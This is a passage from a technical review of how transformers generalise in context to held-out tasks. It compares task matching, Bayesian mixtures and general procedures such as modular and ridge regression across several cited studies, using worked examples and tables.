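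| Examples in the prompt | Queries ratio matching can answer | Queries modular regression can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 (3%) | 29 (3%) |
| 2 | 56 (7%) | 814 (97%) |
| 10 | 243 (29%) | 841 (100%) |
| 31 | 547 (65%) | 841 (100%) |

Even with 31 examples, ratio matching would on average fall short of the 75 per cent that He and colleagues required for their phases.

One example can't distinguish the two methods, and no method could do better than either of them. If (1,2) gives 13, then $a + 2b = 13$, and 29 different pairs $(a,b)$ satisfy this equation. The answer to the query (3,3) is then $3a+3b = 10 - 3b \bmod 29$, which takes each value from 0 to 28 exactly once as $b$ varies, so the example carries no information about the answer.

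A network that reliably answers such queries on held-out tasks must therefore use at least two examples. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it holds even if the researchers are wrong about the network's algorithm.

### The error maps

He et al. tested this on all 841 queries for one held-out task, $(6,6)$, while varying the number of examples. They marked which queries a network answered correctly, then removed those that ratio matching could answer. No single example could have supplied the remaining correct answers.

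(The caption to these maps at one point labels the baseline "Modular Regression", but it must be ratio matching. Once the prompt contains two independent examples, modular regression answers every query, so no network could have got any right that the baseline missed. The caption's own explanation of the colours also refers to ratio matching.)

With one example, two-layer and four-layer networks both got the multiples of that example right and inevitably failed on the rest. With around ten examples, the four-layer network answered almost all queries correctly, although ratio matching can reach at most 281 queries with ten examples. The two-layer network was still correct mainly on the queries that ratio matching could reach.

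This is strong evidence that the four-layer network combined examples. The evidence that depth made the difference is weaker, because the four-layer network also trained on more of the inputs than the two-layer network (80 per cent versus 60 per cent) and in larger batches (1,536 sequences versus 1,024). The task in the maps is also slightly special, since its output depends only on $x+y$.

He and colleagues tested the networks with wrong outputs in the prompt, which gives some idea of how the four-layer network combines examples. Corrupting one output in a long prompt hardly changed that network's accuracy, which held up well even with about 40 per cent of the outputs corrupted. The two-layer network failed at a much lower level of corruption.

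Modular regression as defined above doesn't have this tolerance. Changing the 11 in the earlier prompt to 12 makes the method return 25 for (3,3) instead of 24. With more examples, there are many ways to write the query as a weighted sum of the examples, and they no longer all give the same answer once an output is wrong. He et al. suggest that the network takes a weighted average of the examples, but it isn't obvious that averaging would help in arithmetic that wraps around at 29.

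The network seems more likely to take something like a vote among pairs of examples. A prompt with 31 examples contains 465 pairs. If 12 of the outputs are wrong, 171 pairs still consist of two correct examples. Every independent pair among those gives the same answer, while the wrong answers from other pairs are scattered over the other numbers. Nobody has shown that the network does this, but it would explain the tolerance for wrong outputs and would still be a way of combining examples.

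As Qchohi and Rossi corrupted more of the outputs, the accuracy of their six-layer networks fell smoothly, so the robustness may depend on the network.

### Circles, ratios and the missing addition step

The activity inside the networks shows how they might multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Modulo 29, every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27, so each has a logarithm to base 27. The logarithm of 2 is 15 and that of 3 is 19. Their sum is 34, which becomes 6 because these logarithms wrap around at 28, and the logarithm of 2·3 = 6 is also 6. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding two positions on a circle with 28 steps.

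He and colleagues found such circles in the two-layer network. They passed all 841 inputs through one attention head in the first layer and plotted the head's output along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed a circle made of smaller circles, with 28 positions on each. The first number of the input determined the position on the large circle, and the second number determined the position on the small one. Zero, which has no logarithm, was in the middle. The pattern was the same for every task.

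A head in the second layer attended to earlier examples and produced similar circles, but its circles changed with the task, so they carried information from the prompt. The first-layer pattern broke down in networks that had trained on too few tasks to solve new ones.

After representing the numbers this way, the four-layer network divides them, producing nearly the same internal vector for all inputs with the same ratio $y/x$. A network needs these ratio features to find an example that it can rescale, and the two-layer network has them too.

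With two examples, the last layer of the four-layer network produces almost identical vectors for different queries, except for queries that share their ratio with one of the examples. This is the pattern of ratio matching, even though two independent examples are already enough for modular regression. With more examples, the vectors begin to group together queries that have the same answer, $ax+by$. He and colleagues describe this change as an "algorithmic shift" from ratio matching to modular regression. The two-layer network shows only the ratio pattern.

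The first half of this shift is better supported than the second. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction, so queries with the same answer would probably end up with similar vectors in any accurate network. A network could use modular regression, or solve for $a$ and $b$ and apply them to the query. Both methods give the same answers, so both could produce this pattern.

He and colleagues also searched the network's feed-forward layers (the layers between attention steps, which process each position separately) for signs of addition like those found in earlier work on modular addition, but found nothing conclusive. So the internal evidence covers how the network represents numbers and ratios, while the evidence that it combines examples comes only from the error maps.

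### What "skill composition" refers to

The experiments support a different account from the one in the paper's subtitle and introduction. The subtitle includes the phrase "skill composition", and the introduction describes the network as first learning its training tasks and then combining the solved tasks into a general solution, which would mean that it recombines tasks.

He and colleagues analyse the skills of representing numbers, multiplying and adding. The network uses these skills to rescale and add up the *in-context examples*. None of the skills is a training task, and neither algorithm involves one. The error maps show that the four-layer network combined examples.

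The network could in principle have built held-out tasks by recombining training tasks. For any input, the output under $(3,5)$ is the output under $(3,2)$, plus the output under $(7,5)$, minus the output under $(7,2)$. With 256 training tasks, each value of $a$ and each value of $b$ occurs in about nine tasks on average, so many held-out tasks can be built this way. But to select which tasks to recombine, the network would need $a$ and $b$, which no single example determines. It would therefore still have to combine examples, even if it also recombined tasks. Recombining tasks would also do little to explain the two-layer network, whose errors depend on the ratios in the prompt.

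*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing what people usually mean by composition. Its task nests one exponential inside another, $b^{a^x} \bmod 59$. With $a=2$, $b=6$ and $x=3$, the inner function gives 2³ = 8 and the outer one gives 6⁸ mod 59 = 4. Every value of $a$ and $b$ occurred in training, but the researchers held out 20 per cent of the pairs.

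Some of the eight-layer networks were trained on prompts that showed examples of $a^x$, then examples of $b^x$, then the nested function. On held-out pairs, these networks made relatively few errors on the first nested query, before any nested example had appeared in the prompt. Other networks were trained on the same kinds of examples, but no prompt contained both the parts and the nested function. These networks had to learn the nested function from its own examples, and made more errors even after many such examples.

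The networks that saw the parts couldn't pass the first function's output directly to the second, because the examples give $a^x$ modulo 59, while the nested function needs the exponent modulo 58. For $a=2$ and $x=6$, the prompt would show 64 as 5, but the correct exponent is 6. So the network has to infer something about $a$ and use it in a new calculation. Probes could read the correct exponent and the value of $b$ from the network's activity during the nested queries, most clearly in the fifth and sixth layers.

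To check that the networks relied on the parts, Lee and colleagues showed them examples for one pair $(a,b)$ and then tested them on the nested function for another. Networks trained with ten examples of each part and four of the nested function failed completely, and nested examples didn't help. Networks trained with four examples of each part and sixteen of the nested function improved slightly as they saw more nested examples. These networks seem to have learned both methods, combining the parts when necessary and otherwise learning the nested function directly.

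In this experiment, unlike in He and colleagues', the network combines two separate functions. It still gets both from the prompt, so it is not recombining tasks stored in the weights either.

### One procedure or a collection of rules?

The results are also consistent with modular regression being a collection of heuristics rather than a single general procedure. These heuristics, such as rescaling a matching example or adding two others, would together cover more queries as the prompt grows, and the network would never compute the hidden pair $(a,b)$ by one compact formula.

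The gradual improvement with more examples supports this. An exact solver would be nearly perfect after two random examples, but the four-layer network still behaved like a ratio matcher at that point and needed several more examples. However, an imprecise version of a single procedure would also improve gradually, so we can't tell from the accuracy curve which explanation is right.

The evidence for a collection of rules is better in a related kind of algebra. The numbers in He and colleagues' experiments always mean the same thing, so a network can store facts about them in its weights, such as their positions on a circle. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving the symbols new meanings in every sequence.

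The tasks use finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them, such as addition on a clock face or the rotations and reflections of a square. Each prompt assigns random letters to the elements and lists products such as "kk = m", so the same letter may stand for a different element in the next prompt. The main network had four layers, and its training sequences contained 200 products each.

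The network can answer many queries by copying from the prompt. The final product had already appeared in about 90 per cent of prompts with 200 facts, and in 45 per cent of those with 50. Todd and colleagues therefore tested the network on prompts that contained neither the product nor its reverse. With enough facts, it was still almost always right. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups it had never trained on.

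Some of these queries need only one earlier fact and a rule. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d is the identity element, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged, so "dp" must be p. As in ratio matching, the earlier fact determines the answer, but the network can't copy the answer from it.

Others require several facts. Take a group with the elements k, m, r and s, and a prompt that includes

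kk = m, kr = s, ks = k

and asks for "km". In a group, multiplying k by different elements always gives different results. Three of the four results are taken, so "km" must be r. No single one of these facts would be enough. Todd and colleagues call this method closure-based cancellation: the network collects the elements that belong to the group and eliminates those that the facts rule out.

A third method uses associativity to combine three facts. If gh = y, xg = f and fh = z, then xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z.

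Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each rule and calculated what share of the non-copyable queries it could solve, averaged over prompts of different lengths. They applied the rules in order, so each figure counts only the queries that the earlier rules left unsolved:

| Rule | Share of queries solved |
|---|---|
| Identity | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 16.9% |
| All three | 84.7% |
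| The trained network | 87.3% |

The totals agree closely, but that doesn't prove that the network uses these rules. On prompts of 50 facts that Todd and colleagues built to test one rule at a time, it scored 99 per cent for identity and 97 per cent for cancellation, but only 60 per cent for associativity. So it probably solves some of the queries in the third row in another way.

For cancellation, they also intervened in the network. They found a set of 16 directions in its final attention layer that appeared to hold the list of group members. When they replaced the activity along these directions with activity from a different prompt, the network gave the answer that followed from the other prompt's list and the original prompt's eliminations 99.8 per cent of the time. They had trained the choice of directions to produce this effect, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. They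 found a second set of directions that held the eliminated elements. The modular arithmetic experiments lack this kind of evidence for a combining step.

The rules appeared in the same order across training runs. The network learned early which elements belong together, then learned to copy facts, and soon after to copy them in reverse. Identity and cancellation then improved together, and associativity came last. Todd and colleagues think the later rules build on copying, since a network has to retrieve facts before it can compare them.

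This network's symbols had no fixed values to place on a circle, so it learned to work with the relations between symbols instead. The circular representations in He and colleagues' networks therefore probably arose because the numbers had fixed meanings, not because a transformer needs such representations to combine examples.

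## Linear functions from part of the task space: does the model pick the closest training task?

With ordinary linear functions, unlike in modular arithmetic, a held-out task can be nearly identical to a training task. The functions $2a+3b$ and $2a+3.1b$ give nearly the same output for most inputs, so a network that has learned one can seem to have learned the other. Researchers therefore have to calculate how well task matching would do before concluding that a network does more than that.

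### The Bayesian account

Suppose a network has trained on $M$ linear tasks with weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, all equally common, and every output includes random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the best possible predictor for prompts from these tasks. It applies to the query the weight vector

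$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)} .$$

For each training task, the predictor adds up the task's squared errors on the in-context examples and gives the task a weight that falls exponentially as this total grows. No other predictor has a lower expected squared error on the training tasks, so training to reduce that error should push a network towards this one.

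Suppose there are two training tasks, $2a+2b$ and $2a+4b$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the hidden rule is $2a+5b$. The prompt shows that (0,1) gives 5. The training tasks miss this by 3 and 1, so almost all the weight goes to $2a+4b$, and the prediction for (1,1) is 6 instead of 7. More examples won't fix this, because the weights $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, which keeps the coefficient of $b$ between 2 and 4.

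Now suppose the hidden rule is $2a+3b$, so (0,1) gives 3. Both training tasks are off by 1, so they get equal weight. Their average is $2a+3b$, so the prediction for (1,1) is 5. This is correct, although neither training task gives 5.

A mixture of training tasks can look like something new. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) shows this with transformers. A network trained only on step functions, which jump from one level to another, predicted smooth curves. Another network, trained on sine waves and on straight lines, predicted a sloping sine wave when the examples came from a gently sloping one. In both cases the exact Bayesian average had the same shape as the network's prediction. So an output that no single training task could produce doesn't rule out the soft form of task matching.

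Mixing has limits even inside the training range. Two step functions can average to a curve that goes up and then down, but each fits part of that curve badly. The Bayesian predictor therefore gives them little weight and predicts something much flatter.

Mixtures can also get worse as the prompt gets longer. Müller and colleagues take a predictor that knows only two kinds of coin, which land heads 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and show it tosses of a fair coin. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, it gives a nearly perfect 49.8 per cent chance of heads. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it puts nearly all the weight on the 60 per cent coin and predicts 60 per cent. Least squares would improve with more data. In modular arithmetic, the six-layer networks with few training tasks also got worse as the prompt got longer.

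Real networks don't follow the formula on every prompt. Müller and colleagues found that when a prompt was very unlikely under the training tasks, their network did something close to nearest-neighbour prediction.

### When there are too many tasks to match

Raventós and colleagues tested how far transformers follow the Bayesian predictor. They drew a fixed set of random eight-dimensional training tasks and varied the size of the set, up to about a million. Prompts had up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25. The standard network saw 128 million prompts regardless of the number of tasks. The held-out tasks were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training tasks and not from a new region.

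For tasks from the whole distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression,

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists their outputs. This is least squares with an added term, $\sigma^2 I$, that pulls the coefficients towards zero to allow for noise. It needs no list of training tasks, so it is a general procedure.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the Bayesian predictor on those tasks and did poorly on held-out ones. With more tasks, it did much better than the Bayesian predictor on held-out tasks and somewhat worse on training tasks. So the network solved new tasks because it had not fully minimised its training error.

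With up to 16,384 training tasks, training on more prompts per task pushed the network towards its stored tasks. With 32,768 or more, extra training surprisingly brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the set of tasks stayed the same. Raventós and colleagues call this crossover the task-diversity threshold. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller network, and it rose from roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tasks as the dimension went from 8 to 32.

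Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had just stored its training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in the Bayesian formula with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on held-out tasks. The network still did better than this modified formula. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network did no better there than the Bayesian predictor, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

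These results concern predictions, and a network could presumably reach the predictions of ridge regression in more than one way. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the same setting with kernel regression in place of a transformer. Kernel regression answers with a weighted sum over training prompts, using a fixed measure of each one's similarity to the new prompt. If the claim in the title is right, a method that compares whole prompts with stored ones can also learn in context. A model that applies a general procedure across tasks might then be doing so through a kind of prompt matching.

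### Training on one side of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from all directions, even when they used only a few. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a whole region of tasks is missing from training.

Their tasks were linear functions of 10 variables whose weight vectors had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap, the set of points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed centre. The cap covers half the sphere when $\phi$ is 90 degrees and all of it when $\phi$ is 180 degrees. In the main experiment, every training prompt used a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was not a constraint. Each prompt contained 50 input-output pairs, and the network had to predict the last output from everything before it. The researchers then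 tested the networks on tasks in narrow bands at different angles from the centre, up to the point opposite it.

Task matching makes a definite prediction here. If a network applies the unit vector $w$ when the true task is $w^*$, and the angle between them is $\alpha$, its expected squared error (ignoring noise) is

$$\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\alpha .$$

With a cap of 120 degrees and a test task at 175 degrees, the closest training task is 55 degrees away. A model that picked it would have an error of $2 - 2\cos 55° \approx 0.85$, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

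Goddard and colleagues treat the closest task as the best that the Bayesian predictor can do outside the cap. This isn't quite right, because an average of several tasks in the cap falls inside the sphere and can lie closer to the test task. The best possible average for the 120-degree cap has an error of about 0.25. A Bayesian predictor wouldn't normally find this average, since with little noise and 49 examples it concentrates on the best-fitting tasks. But it is a useful lower limit, because no weighting of tasks from the cap can do better. The same calculation for other caps gives:

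| Cap angle $\phi$ | Share of the sphere in the cap | Error of the closest task, tested at 175° | Error of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| 105° | 78% | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Goddard and colleagues trained 12 networks on caps from 15 to 180 degrees. Below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it. Above about 120 degrees, the error was low and roughly the same at every test angle, even on the far side of the sphere. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135 degrees. The cap sizes were 15 degrees apart, so both figures are approximate.

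They then trained 480 more networks, varying the cap and also limiting the number of training tasks to between 4 and 2,048. These fell into three groups:

- With too few tasks, networks failed on new tasks even inside their own cap. Wide caps needed more tasks, presumably because the same number of tasks lies further apart in a wide cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded inside the cap and failed outside it.
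- With many tasks from a wide cap, they succeeded everywhere.

A network succeeded in this comparison if its error was below 0.04 on the table's scale (Goddard and colleagues divide by the maximum of 4 and require less than 0.01). To reach that error at 175 degrees, matching the closest training task would require a cap of about 163 degrees, and the best average of training tasks would require one of about 143 degrees. Networks with 2,048 training tasks made the transition to success at a cap near 120 degrees, so they were neither applying the closest training task nor averaging training tasks.

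The share of the sphere that the training tasks cover doesn't seem to determine the threshold for generalising. The table also shows that a 120-degree cap leaves out only 6 per cent of the sphere in 10 dimensions. In three dimensions it leaves out 25 per cent, yet the transition still came at about 120 degrees. Varying the network's depth between 2 and 10 layers didn't change the threshold either.

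Some of the failures below 120 degrees came from networks trained on 90-degree caps, which cover half the sphere. These networks could solve unseen tasks in their own half but failed in the other, so they hadn't learned least squares, which handles both halves identically. They could have solved any task in the other half by flipping the sign of every output in the prompt, which turns the task $w$ into $-w$, solving that task, and flipping the answer back.

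Goddard and colleagues point out that networks already did better than the closest task with caps of 45 degrees and up. This is weak evidence of anything new, because the closest task has an error of 3.29 for a 45-degree cap, and a network could beat that just by answering zero.

On tasks within the training cap, networks trained on narrow caps did better than least squares when the prompt had few examples, because they had learned which tasks were likely. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error didn't drop exactly to zero after 10 examples. Similar transitions occurred in a classification task and in small nonlinear functions, at cap angles between about 60 and 135 degrees.

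Nobody has derived the 120-degree figure from theory. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on error that grows with the distance between the training and test task distributions. This limit allows larger errors on more distant tasks but doesn't require them, so it is compatible with both the failures and the flat error above the threshold.

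### Two sets of directions inside one network

The error on held-out tasks can rule out task matching, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. Yan and colleagues looked at the internal activity of networks trained on three kinds of data. For linear regression in six dimensions, the task is the weight vector. For rolls of biased six-sided dice, the task is the bias of the die. For chains of symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before, the task is the table of transition probabilities.

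They began with networks trained on only three tasks. For each task, they averaged the activity in a middle layer late in long prompts, then subtracted the average over all three tasks. The result is the *task vector* $\theta_k$. The activity $h_t$ at position $t$ was then close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. As the prompt grew, the coefficients closely followed the Bayesian weights $p_k$ for the three tasks. So the middle layers held a record of how well each training task fitted the prompt so far. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two more layers are enough to look up each task's prediction and mix the predictions with these weights.

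To test whether the rest of the network used these coefficients, the researchers replaced them with random ones and compared the network's output with the mixture that the new coefficients called for. In the symbol chains, the mismatch fell from 0.23 to 0.06 (Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). Steering to the most heavily weighted task alone gave 0.09, and swapping two of the task vectors gave 0.14. The network therefore mixed its training tasks, as the Bayesian account predicts, instead of picking the closest one.

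To see what happens on held-out tasks, Yan and colleagues added between 1 and 1,024 rare tasks to the three frequent ones. The rare tasks made up 10 per cent of the training prompts. The network still acted like the Bayesian predictor when there were few rare tasks, but with many, its predictions came closer to those of a method that uses only the prompt: counting how often each side of the die came up, running ridge regression, or counting transitions between symbols.

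Activity on held-out tasks also changed. Early in training, much of it lay in the directions of the three task vectors. In networks trained on many rare tasks, it gradually moved out of those directions until the overlap was no greater than chance.

The regression networks showed that these directions matter, since deleting the task-vector directions harmed only the frequent tasks and deleting a nearly perpendicular set harmed only the held-out ones. The other two kinds of data gave the same pattern:

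| Data | Directions deleted | Loss of the prompt's benefit, frequent tasks | Loss of the prompt's benefit, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Perpendicular set | 4% | 96% |
| Symbol chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Symbol chains | Perpendicular set | 2% | 99.6% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the network did worse than it would have with no useful prompt. Deleting random perpendicular directions had an effect of about 3 per cent.

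The researchers found the perpendicular directions by searching for ones whose removal hurt the network on rare training tasks, so removing them was bound to do some damage. The damage also extended to tasks outside the training set and was nearly total, which the search did not guarantee. The perpendicular directions also carried information about the running statistics of the prompt, which a general procedure would need.

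### Does more data bring task matching back?

Adding rare tasks while keeping their total share at 10 per cent also reduces the data for each one. Yan and colleagues separated these two changes in the symbol chains by giving each rare task a constant amount of data. The network then kept using Bayesian task matching with up to 256 rare tasks, whereas in the original design it had switched by that point. Making the network 16 times wider only delayed the switch, from about 32 rare tasks to about 390.

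They conclude that scarce data per task drives the switch, not the number of tasks. This seems right up to 256 tasks, but the networks were already moving towards the switch by then. A run with 1,024 rare tasks did switch, even though each task still had half as much data as in the runs that held data per task constant. So the number of tasks may matter as well.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) presents a theory of training on sequences of symbols drawn from one of many fixed distributions. In this theory, a predictor that relies only on the prompt becomes available early in training, and one specialised to the training distributions emerges only once the number of training tokens exceeds the number of parameters that define those distributions. Trained transformers closely matched both predictions.

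This fits part of what Raventós and colleagues observed. Below their threshold, networks first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, and in their smaller networks the turning point came later when there were more tasks. Above the threshold, the theory fits less well. Defining 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions takes only about 262,000 numbers, and the standard network saw about two billion outputs, yet more training still moved it towards ridge regression. Training the smaller networks four times as long didn't shift their threshold. Either the rule for symbol sequences doesn't carry over to regression, or these networks would return to task matching only after far more training than anyone has tried.

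### Where task vectors break down

The task-vector account depends on the prompt having a compact summary. Counts are enough for dice and symbol chains, and ridge regression needs only running totals. Yan and colleagues constructed a case without such a summary by hiding a balanced string of 20 brackets among random digits. The hidden string is the task, and there are 16,796 possible strings.

A network learned to predict these sequences nearly as well as possible, but its activity no longer settled into a fixed vector for each task. Where a bracket had to match a much earlier one, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the network's activity. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 per cent unexplained, while the entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3 per cent, so the network apparently kept track of the whole sequence. Task vectors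 are therefore not a universal feature of in-context learning, and averaging can produce a vector that doesn't represent anything the network uses.

The evidence from pretrained language models is more tentative. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on familiar word tasks, such as translating into French or giving a word's opposite, and on unnatural tasks they made up, such as giving the first letter of a word or writing the word twice. As examples accumulated, the models' activity on familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector, but on unnatural tasks it stayed almost perpendicular to the familiar task vectors. One model, Gemma-3-4B, was an exception.

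This resembles the result from the small networks, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The researchers couldn't know whether the unnatural tasks were absent from the models' training text. They also didn't delete any directions in these models, so the results don't show that the models solve the two sets of tasks by different methods.

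### Recombining tasks, or regression within their span

A network that generalizes beyond its training tasks might be recombining them, or it might be running a general procedure such as least squares. These are hard to tell apart for linear functions, because any ten linearly independent linear functions of 10 variables can produce every other one as a weighted sum. If the weights can take any value, including negative ones, then choosing the weights that fit the prompt is linear regression in different coordinates.

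*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating matching from combining. In the simplest version of the setup, some training tasks are multiples of $a$, such as $2a$, and others are multiples of $b$, such as $3b$, but none contains both variables. The test task is a sum such as $2a+3b$.

They prove that a single layer of linear attention can solve these sums if the prompt is long enough. With the best weights for the training tasks, its prediction for a query $x_q$ approaches

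$$\hat y = x_q^\top P\, w^*,$$

where $w^*$ is the hidden task and $P$ is a projection onto the span of the training tasks, which means everything that adding and scaling them can produce. Here the span includes both $a$ and $b$, so the projection leaves $2a+3b$ unchanged. If the layer trains only on multiples of $a$, the projection removes the $b$ part and the layer predicts $2a$, no matter how many examples it gets.

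If all the training tasks lie in one $r$-dimensional subspace and the test tasks lie in another at an angle $\theta$ to it, the error approaches $r\sin^2\theta$ plus noise. Kwon and colleagues checked this with six-layer transformers on tasks in 20 dimensions, using five-dimensional subspaces. Networks trained on one subspace had the predicted error, which at 90 degrees is as bad as always answering zero. Networks trained on two perpendicular subspaces had an error close to zero on tasks from the subspaces in between, given long prompts.

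Matching the closest training task would not achieve this. For a test subspace halfway between the two, the best single training task gives an average error of 2.5, half the error from always answering zero. A mixture of training tasks could in principle be exact, since $2a+3b$ is the average of $4a$ and $6b$. But each of those tasks fits the prompt badly, so the Bayesian predictor would give both very little weight.

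The experiment also worked with curves. A transformer trained on multiples of three cosine waves, one wave at a time, could predict blends of all three. When it trained on only one of the waves, its error grew as the blend moved away from that wave.

In one sense this is recombination, because the network learned the $a$ direction and the $b$ direction from different tasks. But the layer in the proof takes one step of gradient descent on the in-context examples, restricted to the directions that occurred in training, rather than retrieving $2a$ and $3b$ and adding them. It uses the same procedure for every task in the span. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, a follow-up by the same group (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), supports the reading that the layer learns directions rather than individual tasks. When training tasks come from overlapping subspaces, the layer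 first learns the directions that the subspaces share and then quickly learns the rest.

*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds that a model that specialises in tasks with few directions does better on those tasks but is less robust on others. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to all their training tasks, as the projection would predict.

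Lying within the span of the training tasks may be necessary for success on a test task, but it isn't sufficient. Kwon and colleagues suggest that apparent success out of distribution generally occurs because the test task lies within that span. But even a 15-degree cap contains ten independent directions, so it spans the entire 10-dimensional space, and Goddard and colleagues' networks still failed outside their caps until the caps reached about 120 degrees. One difference between the studies is that Kwon and colleagues' training tasks are symmetrical, with $-w$ as likely as $w$, whereas a cap lies to one side.

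The evidence favours the view that networks trained on a wide enough variety of tasks use a general procedure close to least squares. Their error is about the same at every angle from the training cap, while a network that built new tasks from stored ones might do worse on more distant tasks. When Yan and colleagues deleted the vectors of the three frequent tasks from their regression networks, the networks did no worse on held-out tasks. The networks could still have been recombining the rare tasks, whose vectors remained, though the prompt statistics in the perpendicular directions make this less likely.

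However, the procedure can fail on linear functions outside the span of the training tasks. When Naim and colleagues trained transformers on one-variable functions, the models' outputs levelled off at the largest values in training. Success on linear functions also cannot show that a network recombines tasks in a stronger sense, because the sum of two linear functions is also linear. A line plus a sine wave would be a better test, since a network that had learned only to fit lines and sine waves separately could not solve it with either procedure alone.

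## New kinds of function: sums, products and nestings of what was trained

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a transformer on the sum of a line and a wave. They had trained the model, which has 9.5 million parameters, on about a billion prompts. Half the prompts used only lines through the origin, $\beta x$, and half used only waves, $\beta\cos(2\pi\omega x)$.

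The network correctly predicted a line or a wave when given points on it. When given points from a weighted sum of the two, it did reasonably well only if one of them dominated. If both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and had little support in the examples.

Training gives a network little guidance on mixtures. The training data had no noise, so every training prompt fitted a line or a wave exactly. Three or more points from a genuine mixture almost never do, so the Bayesian formula gives every known function a weight of zero and makes no prediction. The lack of noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yadlowsky and colleagues found similar results when they added noise.

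Their networks were much better at choosing between families. In another experiment, one family was linear functions that used all 20 input variables, and the other was linear functions that used only two of them. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 weights but usually enough to find two. A network trained on an even mix of both families did about as well on each as a network trained on that family alone, so having to recognise the family made almost no difference to its performance.

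For functions that used around four variables, the mixed network's predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks. A Bayesian average over the two families would also fall in between, so this result alone doesn't show that the network was combining them. Its failure on lines plus waves suggests that it had no general ability to blend families.

The network also failed on some functions from a family it was trained on. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion prompts would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled uncommon frequencies but failed on extreme ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any built-in ability to generalise. For mixtures and extreme frequencies, they only plot predictions for individual prompts, which doesn't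 show how large the errors are on average.

### A new rule treated as a familiar kind

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested transformers on kinds of function they had not been trained on. They trained each transformer on one family of functions of 20 variables, which was either linear functions $w^\top x$, quadratic functions $w^\top x^2$ (which square each input before weighting it), or small two-layer neural networks. They tested every transformer on all three families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model from each family directly to the same in-context examples.

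Given enough examples from an unfamiliar family of functions, a network had about the same error as an ordinary fitted model from its *training* family. For instance, a network trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic functions as a fitted linear function would.

The clearest sign of this is that when networks trained on linear or quadratic functions were tested on an unfamiliar rule, their error peaked at exactly 20 examples. Fitting a linear model produces the same peak. With 20 weights and 20 examples, exactly one linear function passes through all the examples, and if the real rule isn't linear, that function may need very large weights.

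A linear fit to a quadratic rule can be badly wrong when the number of examples equals the number of variables. Suppose the hidden rule is $a^2+b^2$, and the prompt shows that (1, 1) gives 2 and (−1, −1.1) gives 2.21. The only linear function that fits both is $44.1a - 42.1b$, which returns 44.1 for the query (1, 0). The correct answer is 1. If we add a third example, that (0, 1) gives 1, no linear function fits all three, and least squares returns about −0.9, which is still wrong but much closer. We would not expect a network that had worked out the quadratic rule to make such large errors when the number of examples equals the number of variables.

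The fall after the peak doesn't mean the network is learning the new rule, either. The inputs are as likely to be negative as positive, and squaring removes the sign, so these quadratic functions have no linear trend. As examples accumulate, the best linear fit approaches zero everywhere.

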